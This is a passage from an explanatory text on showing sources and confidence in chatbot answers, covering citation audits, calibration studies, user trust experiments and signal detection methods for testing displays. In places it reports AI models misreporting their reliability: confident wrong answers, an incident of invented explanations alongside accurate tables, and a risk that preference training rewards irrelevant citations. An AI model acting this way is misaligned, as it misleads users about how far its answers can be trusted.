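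The notes the agents used to pass on their findings were part of the problem. They merged several documents, so the agent that wrote the answer couldn't easily tell which document a fact came from. When the researchers replaced the notes with extracts that each came from one document, recall rose by about 5%. An instruction about citing sources helped about as much. A fire service loses the source of a report in the same way when a dispatcher merges several phone calls into one line.

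An answer's professional appearance may be a poor guide to its accuracy. In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published a study of more than 3,100 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also said that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. The company graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

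Most of these audits concern news, where facts change fast and many sources have political aims. A designer of a medical or legal chatbot would have to test its citations on medical or legal questions. Even for news, the models in the 2025 audits are now old.

A developer can also check citations before showing them, for example by having a second model compare each claim with the cited passage. Suppose this check catches 80% of the unsound citations and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. In the answer with six sound citations and two unsound ones, it would leave an average of 5.7 sound citations and 0.4 unsound ones. Precision would rise from 75% to 93%, while recall would fall only from 60% to 57%.

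### Whether people look at the sources

Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested whether people check citations. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers in square brackets. Some participants got citations to web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got random pages from other people's questions.

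Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%), where checking meant moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. They presumably opened and read the cited pages even less often. More than half of the participants who saw citations never checked any. In the Penn State experiment, nearly half of the people given an optional button for checking information clicked it, so an obvious button may work better than a small number in brackets.

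Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised it no more than one did. The benefit disappeared when participants checked a random citation. They rated those answers at 7.55 on average, which wasn't significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Participants seldom checked citations, though they could apparently recognize an irrelevant one when they did.

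Participants also trusted answers less when they checked the citations. This doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt.

In the experiment on confirmation bias, by contrast, citations had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot's performance or morality. Participants saw screenshots of six chatbot answers on divisive political topics such as gun laws and abortion. Researchers had set up the chatbot to answer as a liberal, moderate or conservative, with three citations or none. They analysed the ratings of 66 people who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Answers that confirmed a participant's beliefs scored about half a point higher for performance, on a seven-point scale, than answers that challenged them, and about one point higher for morality.

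These results don't necessarily conflict. A citation can sway people who ask how far away the Moon is because they may have no opinion to defend, while people with firm views on abortion may distrust any source cited in an answer that opposes their view. The political study was also small, so a small effect of citations could have gone unnoticed. Its participants saw the answers as screenshots and couldn't open the sources, and the study didn't vary the quality of the citations.

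Other evidence on whether people notice the quality of citations is mixed. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which answers people preferred from chatbots with web search. Citations that supported a claim and irrelevant citations made an answer more popular by almost the same amount (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 in its statistical model). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *SciArena* (2025) made a similar comparison for questions about scientific literature, and its users clearly preferred relevant, correctly placed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations and marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

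People who compare answers about research may know the subject better or read more carefully than people asking everyday questions. Readers can also easily spot a mismatch with a reference list, but they have to open a web page to see that it is irrelevant.

If most users don't distinguish good citations from bad, training a model on their preferences may teach it to add links that don't support its claims, and designers can't rely on users to open sources. The answer itself should therefore show each source's type and date.

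### One answer rewritten

The chatbot's original reply to the driver with a six-tonne lorry was "Yes. The bridge has a weight limit of 7.5 tonnes and is open all year." A version with all four cues could read:

> No. The council cut the limit to 3 tonnes (council notice, 12 March 2025). Some route-planning websites still give the old 7.5-tonne limit. I searched on 7 October 2026 and found no source on winter opening. The council's road-closures page didn't load.

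| Cue | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Source | "Council notice", with a link to the sentence that sets the limit |
| Conditions | "No source found on winter opening" and the page that didn't load |
| Date | The dates of the notice and of the search |
| Disagreement | The old limit and the kind of website that still gives it |

The answer has grown from 15 words to 40. A driver in a hurry can stop after "No", and one who has seen 7.5 tonnes on another website can read on to find out why. On a small screen, the designer could hide the last three sentences until the driver taps to see them. The date of the notice and the old limit should stay visible, because participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues did not check the citations in nine out of ten answers.

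## Showing how sure a chatbot is

The rewritten answer about the bridge shows the driver the source and age of the 3-tonne limit, but not how likely the chatbot is to have found the right bridge or read the notice correctly. A developer could add a system confidence, such as "92% confident", like those that pilots and drone operators see. But software can get such a number from a chatbot in several ways, and each measures something different.

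### Where the number comes from

| Method | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the words | How strongly the model favours this wording | Several wordings express the same fact, or the model favours a common error |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How consistently the model gives this answer | The model makes the same error every time |
| The model's stated confidence | The number it produces when someone asks | The number barely changes between right and wrong answers |
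| A separate checker | Whether another model or program accepts the claim | The checker makes the same errors, or its source is wrong |

For a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D. Ordinary sentences are harder because a model can express one fact in many ways. If it gives "7.5" a probability of 50% and "seven and a half" 30%, that answer has a total probability of 80%, but a display that used only the printed words would show 50%. A sentence of 20 words with a probability of 90% each has an overall probability of 12%, however certain the fact is. One way to avoid this is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability it gives to the word "true", which researchers call P(True).

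The tuning that turns a model into a chatbot makes these probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models before and after tuning. They sorted the probabilities into bands and compared the probabilities in each band with the share of answers that were right. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was about 6 percentage points before tuning and 22 points afterwards in the usual chat format, even though the tuned models were more accurate. The six models were open-weight, which means anyone can download and inspect them. Commercial developers often restrict access to the probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

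Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question ten times in separate conversations. If seven answers give 3 tonnes and three give 7.5, the software could show 70% for 3 tonnes. Ten answers are a small sample, so the model's underlying rate of answering "3 tonnes" could be from about 40% to 89% (95% Wilson interval). The method also takes ten times as much computing as asking once.

Comparing a model's repeated answers can expose a guess that changes between attempts, but not an error that the model repeats. If most of the training data give the old limit, all ten answers may be 7.5 tonnes, and the display will show 100% beside a wrong figure. Because the answers come from one model, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent sources would be. Checking the council's notice would reveal the error, but asking the model more times would not.

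The easiest method is to ask the chatbot how sure it is. Its reply is generated text, like its other answers. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training teaches a model how people sound when they are sure, but not how often they are right.

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared to be their own, the models gave confidence percentages 18 points higher on average. When they chose among phrases from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining the model by presenting the answer as the user's when asking for a confidence rating.

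A separate checker can be a second model that compares each claim with a source, or a program that repeats a calculation. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's claims are right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right claims and 20% of the wrong ones. A claim that passes is then 95% likely to be right. If the checker was trained on the same outdated websites as the chatbot, it may accept 90% of the wrong claims, and a pass would then raise the probability only from 80% to 81%.

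Checkers can also report their own confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models' verdicts fit their stated confidence better than older models' did. This shows that the newer models are more consistent, but a consistent checker can still be wrong.

Whichever method a developer uses, she can correct the number against a record of past answers. If answers marked 98% turned out right 84% of the time, the display should show 84% instead. As with any source's record, the correction holds only for questions similar to the past ones.

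### How well calibrated current models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles, and generally underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Their stated confidence therefore falls too little on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

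One test asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual probability from official life tables. With the narrowest margin, the models stated 34% on average when the true figure was about 10%. Across all margins, Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly calibrated (53% stated, 54% actual), while Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, was overconfident (80% stated, 53% actual).

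*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average of

$$(p-y)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a confident error costs most. An answer marked 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

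Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 (lower is better). One human volunteer, with a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as the Pro, scored 0.367, so choosing a recent model doesn't guarantee useful confidence figures.

Five models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so even a well-calibrated model can score worse than this. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. A designer should therefore also look at the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

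A confidence percentage means little without a track record for that model, as results from newer models show. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models read values from pictures of charts and tables, and scored 102 answers from each.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
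| Muse Spark 1.2 | 94% | 95% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89% | 94% |

A user who saw 98% from Gemini and 89% from Claude would trust the wrong one more. The averages may also hide problems. In a harder task, models searched a folder of financial documents for answers that required several linked steps. When the folder also held irrelevant files, accuracy on the questions with the most steps ranged from 38% to 71%. According to Sánchez, the models' stated confidence was the same whether their answers were right or wrong. The accuracy figures depend partly on a lenient grading program, and an audit found some of the study's conclusions sensitive to it.

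An older study, described by Bittel in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, compared chatbots with people and showed how badly a model could once misjudge its own work. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected data over two years from successive versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini), and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. People and chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted American football results and Academy Award winners, and identified sketches, estimating their scores before and after each task.

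People and chatbots were both overconfident beforehand, but only people estimated their scores more accurately afterwards. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated its score at 14.4. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did, and Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the others. These figures are now out of date.

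Cash still recommends asking a chatbot how confident it is, because a low figure is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. But even a low figure can be wrong. On the unanswerable questions in *ConfidenceBench*, the stronger models stated 25% confidence but guessed right far more often.

### What users believe

A model's probabilities don't help users if its prose gives a different impression. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the main experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probabilities.

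Each cell in the table below gives the calibration error in percentage points, followed by how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. For the second figure, 50% is no better than chance.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 10 points, 75% | 15 points, 75% | 14 points, 78% |
| People reading ordinary explanations | 26 points, 59% | 29 points, 60% | 17 points, 59% |
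| People reading wording matched to the model's confidence | 15 points, 69% | 23 points, 65% | 11 points, 69% |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading ordinary explanations could barely tell which were right, and they tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions to cover all levels of model confidence, which made them harder than usual. GPT-4o was right on 63% of them, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. People might overestimate accuracy less with everyday questions.

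Longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while some answers were a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding a paragraph of reasoning may therefore raise trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

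The matched wording in the bottom row used "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" according to the model's probabilities. Participants saw all three wordings regardless of the model's confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues later kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match it. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. The benefit doesn't depend entirely on that choice, because with GPT-3.5 the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result for ordinary explanations. UC Irvine's (2025) summary wrongly describes the study as if participants had seen wording linked to the model's confidence.

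Matched wording helped people judge the model's answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose an answer after reading the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the reader has no better one and, as in these experiments, no time or permission to look it up.

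Telling a model to explain its doubt can introduce errors into a correct answer, as the experiment's materials also show. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to explain why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a shorter explanation, it switched to a wrong answer. It would be safer for the software to put a fixed phrase such as "Not sure:" before the unchanged answer than to have the model give reasons for doubt.

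### What people think "confidence" means

Users may also misunderstand the number itself. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the University of Copenhagen, Meta and OpenAI, reports interviews, a survey and an experiment, all done in the United States in 2025.

In interviews, eight people aged 16 to 29 looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. All wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to "high" or "low" because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured, and several changed their minds during the interview.

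| Interpretation of "85% confident" | What a user might do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if an error would be costly |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Look for the wrong part |
| 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites | Judge the source |
| The chatbot has already verified the answer | Skip checking |

One participant said that a very confident answer would mean the system had double-checked it. This is the most dangerous interpretation because the user then leaves the checking to the chatbot. Another participant used confidence more sensibly, to decide "how much research I should put in myself." A label such as "Right in 84 of the last 100 answers like this" would rule out most of the misreadings, provided that someone had recorded which answers were right.

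The survey covered 1,000 adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when the chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 77% for legal matters, 72% for finance and 42% for role-playing and games. About 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by looking online or reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seldom by asking it for a confidence rating. These are self-reports, but in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations in only one answer in ten.

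For the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and had one of six displays:

- no indicator;
- a high or low confidence label under the answer;
- the same label in a separate, more prominent chat bubble;
- a percentage (85% or 30%);
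- icons for the sources;
- source icons with a sentence that suggested high or low confidence, such as a claim that plant experts agree.

Before participants learned whether the answer was right, the confidence label and the source icons produced the most trust, significantly more than the percentage did. Seeing a percentage didn't make people trust the chatbot more, even though people had preferred percentages in the interviews. The type of display accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in trust, and often none of the displays differed significantly from having no display.

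Researchers put high-confidence and low-confidence labels on both right and wrong chatbot answers. Participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale when the label was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right and wrong answers also received ratings of 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected perceived accuracy as much as correctness did.

After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the display no longer affected trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. A confidence label adds no information once someone knows the truth, but it could still help users of a real chatbot, who have to decide whether to trust an answer before they know if it is right. The result does suggest that a good display can't preserve trust in a chatbot that is often wrong.

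Trust fell further after high-confidence answers (0.57 points on average) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to err towards caution. Part of the larger fall may reflect the higher trust the high-confidence label had created beforehand. Also, a chatbot that marked every answer "low" would give users no way to choose which ones to check.

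They also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical answers, which people trusted less whatever the display. But their tests found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level. The more serious limitation is that the labels were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. The experiment shows that labels can change people's ratings slightly, but not whether accurate labels would help them recognize wrong answers. Participants also saw only one screenshot and had no decision to make.

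### Hedged words, percentages, colours and refusals

| Format | Example | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "The limit is probably 3 tonnes" | Short answers, including spoken ones | People understand "probably" differently |
| Percentage | "3 tonnes (84%)" | Comparing answers when the system has a record | It looks exact even without a record |
| Coloured spans | "Open all year" in amber | Long answers with a few weak claims | Readers may take plain text as verified |
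| Refusal | "I couldn't find a current limit" | Cases where a wrong answer could do serious harm | It withholds answers that would have been right |

Hedged wording suits conversation, but Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people's reliance and trust were highly sensitive to how a model's uncertainty was worded. A developer should use a few fixed phrases, each tied to a range of measured accuracy, so that a word like "probably" keeps the same meaning from one answer to the next.

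Coloured spans had mixed results in two experiments that Warren and colleagues cite. Do and colleagues (2025) found that marking parts of an answer by how factual they were made the answer easier to check and increased people's trust. Bo and colleagues (2025) found that highlighting uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. The colours need a legend that explains what uncoloured text means. If the software checked only the numbers, for example, an uncoloured sentence about winter opening shouldn't look as safe as a checked weight limit.

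A refusal is the strongest warning, but users need to know the reason for it. "I can't answer that" could mean that the chatbot doesn't know, that its rules forbid an answer, or that a search failed, in which case the user can try again. Most refusals on the *ConfidenceBench* questions about the exact words of books came from copyright concerns, not doubt.

Refusing also withholds some right answers, and how many depends on the threshold. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions about weight limits. It is 95% sure of 70 answers and 60% sure of the other 30, and both figures are calibrated. If it answers everything, it will make about 15 or 16 errors. If it refuses the doubtful 30, it will make three or four errors but withhold 18 right answers. That may be a good trade when a lorry has to cross a weak bridge, but it probably isn't when someone is choosing a restaurant, where a hedged answer would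 be more useful.

### One score for a long answer

Suppose an answer contains ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

Suppose a chatbot's answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. A display reading "95% confident" would be accurate for each claim, but a reader who applied it to the whole answer would expect 5% of such answers to contain an error, when about 40% would. Displaying 60%, the chance that every claim is right, might make her reject the answer, although on average 9.5 of its ten claims are right.

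The 60% also assumes that the claims are independent. If all ten come from one page and are right or wrong together, the figure is 95%. If no two errors occur in the same answer, it is 50%. A developer who multiplies the probabilities without knowing how the errors are related can get a result that is much too low or too high.

An average can also hide where the risk is. Suppose nine claims are each 99% likely to be right and the tenth is 60% likely. The average is about 95%, but the chance that all ten are right is 55%. If the display marks the weak claim and the reader confirms it, that chance rises to 91%. If all ten claims were 95% likely to be right, confirming one would raise the chance only from 60% to 63%. For an answer like the first, marking each doubtful claim is much more useful than showing an overall score.

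The marks may have to distinguish between kinds of doubt. For example, a model's summary for intelligence analysts can condense dozens of reports into a few paragraphs, and a sentence in it may be doubtful because the original report was weak or because the model misstated a good one. An analyst would look for another source in the first case and reread the original in the second, but couldn't tell which to do if both were marked in the same shade of amber.

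In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues propose and evaluate eight visual conventions for showing uncertainty in such summaries. They also propose a framework for the kinds of uncertainty that language models introduce, and design a validation system in which three virtual agents help with the analysis. They describe the project as exploratory. Its four prototypes are one interactive simulation and three videos. Prototypes like these are useful for working out what a display could look like, but an agency would still need to test whether analysts judged summaries better with it.

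### A score or the evidence

Sánchez argues for showing evidence instead of confidence. Someone who signs a credit decision or clears a list of military targets is accountable for it, while the model isn't. He wants every claim to have a "receipt", a trace to the file that supports it, which the person can check before signing. In one incident he describes, a model combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. A high score for the numbers would have made the explanations look sound too. This is only one case, and Sánchez didn't test whether receipts improve people's decisions.

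Evidence is also preferable to a score because a user can judge it straight away. If the chatbot quotes a sentence from a council notice, she can assess that sentence however well the chatbot is calibrated. To tell whether its scores are reliable, she would need a record of many answers, since a single claim marked 95% that turns out wrong may be one of the expected 5%.

But evidence takes time to read, and several people Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted that they wouldn't always make the effort. Some answers also have no passage to show. If a chatbot identifies a bird from a blurred photograph, a link to a page about that species doesn't show that the identification is right. In such cases, a score or a list of likely alternatives is the most useful thing the system can offer. Software also needs scores to select which answers to send to a person for review.

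For most factual answers, it seems best to use the chatbot's confidence score to choose which evidence the reader sees first. The software can calculate a score for each claim, mark the claims with the lowest scores and put the supporting passage beside each one. It should show a percentage only if the developer has a record of similar answers from the same model, and the label should describe that record.

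In the bridge answer, the 3-tonne limit needs no score because the driver can read the council's sentence. If the chatbot found no source on winter opening and its repeated answers disagreed, the display could read "Winter opening: no source found, and repeated answers differed." If the repeated answers had all agreed, the display should still read "no source found", because their agreement wouldn't show that the bridge is open in winter.

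## Testing whether the display improves judgement

Suppose a county's fire dispatchers ask a chatbot whether an engine can cross a particular bridge. The developer adds a source and a date to each answer, and marks any claim for which the chatbot found no source. She can't find out whether the new display helps by asking the dispatchers how much they trust the chatbot.

A good display should lower trust in wrong answers and maintain it in right ones, but a single trust score combines trust in both. A higher score may mean that the dispatchers recognize right answers more easily or that the links impressed them, and a lower score may mean that they catch more errors or have lost faith in all the answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argued that trust measures don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, that is, whether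 they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

A questionnaire can still help predict whether people will keep using a system. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) warn that badly calibrated trust could lead nuclear plants to abandon reasonable AI tools for years.

### Comparing two displays

Experts check 100 of the chatbot's answers and find 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of dispatchers sees these answers as plain text (display A), and another sees them with sources, dates and marks (display B).

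| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All answers accepted | 92 | 78 |
| Answers handled correctly | 80 | 86 |

An answer counts as handled correctly if it is right and the dispatcher accepts it, or wrong and she rejects it. With display B, the dispatchers reject four more right answers but also ten more wrong ones. They therefore accept 14 fewer answers in total, which might show up as lower trust on a questionnaire.

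The number of answers handled correctly can also be misleading, because a dispatcher who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80, the same as the group with display A.

### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two things from how ready they are to say "yes". Here, "yes" means accepting an answer. If $H$ is the share of right answers that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, the measure of discrimination, d-prime, is

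$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the two displays,

$$d'_A=1.64-0.84\approx 0.8\qquad d'_B=1.28-(-0.52)\approx 1.8$$

Someone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d-prime of zero, however many she accepts. Under the theory's usual assumptions, if the dispatchers compared a right answer with a wrong one, they would find the right one more believable about 71% of the time with display A and 90% with display B.

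A second measure, the criterion, describes readiness to accept:

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

With this definition, a lower number means that people accept answers more readily. The number is −1.2 for display A and −0.4 for display B, so display B also made the dispatchers more cautious. But caution alone can't explain the result. If their d-prime had stayed at 0.8 while they became cautious enough to accept only 90% of right answers, they would still have accepted about 14 of the 20 wrong ones, rather than the six they did accept.

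Some studies count rejection as the "yes" response. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), for example, uses these formulas to measure how well chatbots refuse unsafe requests. Switching which response counts as "yes" reverses the sign of the criterion but leaves d-prime unchanged.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear energy, have proposed using signal detection theory to compare users' trust in a language model with the model's trustworthiness. Their paper, *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (Kovesdi, Yamani and colleagues, 2025), is concerned with the mistakes of using unreliable models and neglecting reliable ones at nuclear plants. In the dispatchers' test, the experts establish which answers deserve trust, and the dispatchers' decisions show which answers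 they relied on, though reliance is not strictly the same as trust.

*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes experiments then under way on colour-coding a language model's confidence. The researchers were recording behaviour, trust and eye movements, so they could tell, for example, whether a colour raised trust without changing what people did.

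D-prime can't be calculated when someone accepts all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual correction adds half an answer to each count of acceptances and one to each total, so 0 of 20 becomes 0.5 of 21. The formula also assumes that right answers vary as much in believability as wrong ones do. If they don't, d-prime can change when only the person's readiness to accept answers has changed. A tester can check this assumption by asking people to rate each answer as well as accept or reject it.

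D-prime also doesn't show whether a display is worth having. If 98 of every 100 answers were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, display B would lead people to reject about five more right answers and only one more wrong one. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer was at least five times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it probably is when an engine has to cross a weak bridge.

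### Whether users know when they are right

After each decision, the tester can ask the dispatcher how likely it is that she handled the answer correctly. If dispatchers using display A say 90% on average but are right 80% of the time, they are overconfident by 10 percentage points.

The tester should also compare dispatchers' confidence in their right and wrong decisions. If a dispatcher's confidence averages 90% when she is right and 88% when she is wrong, it is little help in deciding when to ring the council. If display B changed these averages to 90% and 60%, she could better use her confidence to choose which decisions to check, even if she made the same number of mistakes.

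### Setting up the test

The participants should be people who will use the display. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. A novice may not know that a council notice outranks a route-planning website. An experienced dispatcher may already know half the bridges and gain little from either display. Yamani and colleagues planned to compare university students with laboratory employees to see how much such differences matter.

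The task should end in a decision, such as which road to send the engine down. Dispatchers should be able to open sources and make phone calls, because the display is supposed to prompt them to check. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that researchers often confuse doubting an answer, checking it and using it in a decision. A tester who records all three can see where the display failed. If dispatchers doubted a wrong answer but didn't check it, checking may have been too slow. If they checked it and still used it, the source may have been hard to understand.

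The wrong answers used in the test should be ones the chatbot has actually given, because invented errors may be too easy to spot. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) planted one error in each faulty restaurant recommendation and always showed a review that revealed it. The five language models tested as checkers caught at least 99% of the errors under every condition, so their results couldn't show whether one display was better than another at revealing errors.

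If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, a tester needs 1,000 answers to include 20 errors. Adding extra errors makes the test practical, but people who keep meeting errors stay more alert than they would at work. It seems best to compare displays first on a set with extra errors, then test the best one in longer sessions at the real error rate.

Participants should be assigned to displays at random, and every group should see the same answers. If one display adds two lines of text, a third group could see two lines of neutral text instead, because longer answers can raise readers' confidence whatever they contain.

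A group without the chatbot shows whether people would do better alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in a study of 876 people, showing AI advice lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 13 points when something was. It also made people less willing to say that they didn't know. The answer form should therefore include "unsure", or the tester will count guesses as acceptances and rejections. She can analyse the "unsure" replies separately, because "unsure" followed by a phone call is often the best response.

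The number of participants matters as much as the number of answers. If a dispatcher accepts 6 of 20 wrong answers, their true rate of accepting wrong answers could be anywhere from 15% to 52% (95% Wilson interval). Thirty dispatchers who judge 100 answers each provide only 30 independent results, not 3,000.

The tester should also choose her main measure in advance. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), people marked biased words in news text after training with different displays. Highlighted examples improved d-prime. A gauge of how much bias a text contained improved F1, a common score, but not d-prime. F1 ignores the unbiased words that people correctly leave unmarked. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported the gauge as either a success or a failure.

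Finally, the test should measure time and workload. If display B adds ten seconds per answer, 100 answers take almost 17 minutes longer, or nearly three minutes for each of the six extra answers handled correctly. Dispatchers can rate their workload, but measuring how well they do a second task, such as taking calls, shows how much the extra effort interferes with their other work.

### Cases in which the cue misleads

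Display B's results have another possible explanation. Suppose its cues lined up with the answers like this:

| | Cue favours the answer | Cue warns against it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 14 |

Dispatchers who always obeyed the cue would accept 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, as in the first table. They would have learned to read the display but would add no judgement of their own, so the developer could have the software reject the doubtful answers automatically.

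The 14 cases in which the cue misleads show the difference. A wrong answer might appear beside a recent council notice about another bridge, and a right answer might have an undated source. If dispatchers open the notice and catch three of the six wrong answers, they are using the cue as a reason to look. The tester should report these cases separately and keep them about as common as they are in real use, because participants who see too many will learn to ignore a cue that is normally useful.

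In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers deliberately made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether to accept it.

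Participants who saw the two conclusions agree accepted the advice more often, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Seeing the conclusions disagree didn't change participants' decisions. Mishra and colleagues analysed right and wrong advice separately because accepting more advice from a system that is right three times in four can easily raise accuracy, even if people judge the advice no better. Their experiment shows how people can overuse agreement, but not whether seeing it would help them when it makes an answer more likely to be right, as it does in many real systems.

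### Judging before or after seeing the answer

If a dispatcher already believes that a bridge's limit is 3 tonnes and the chatbot gives the same figure, she may accept it without relying on it. To separate agreement from reliance, the tester can ask for her judgement before and after she sees the answer. The tester can then count how often people who started with a different answer switch to the AI's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". The tester should calculate it separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

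For numbers, the "weight of advice" shows how far someone moved:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a dispatcher first estimates a river's level at 2.0 m, reads 3.0 m from the chatbot and settles on 2.6 m, the weight is 0.6.

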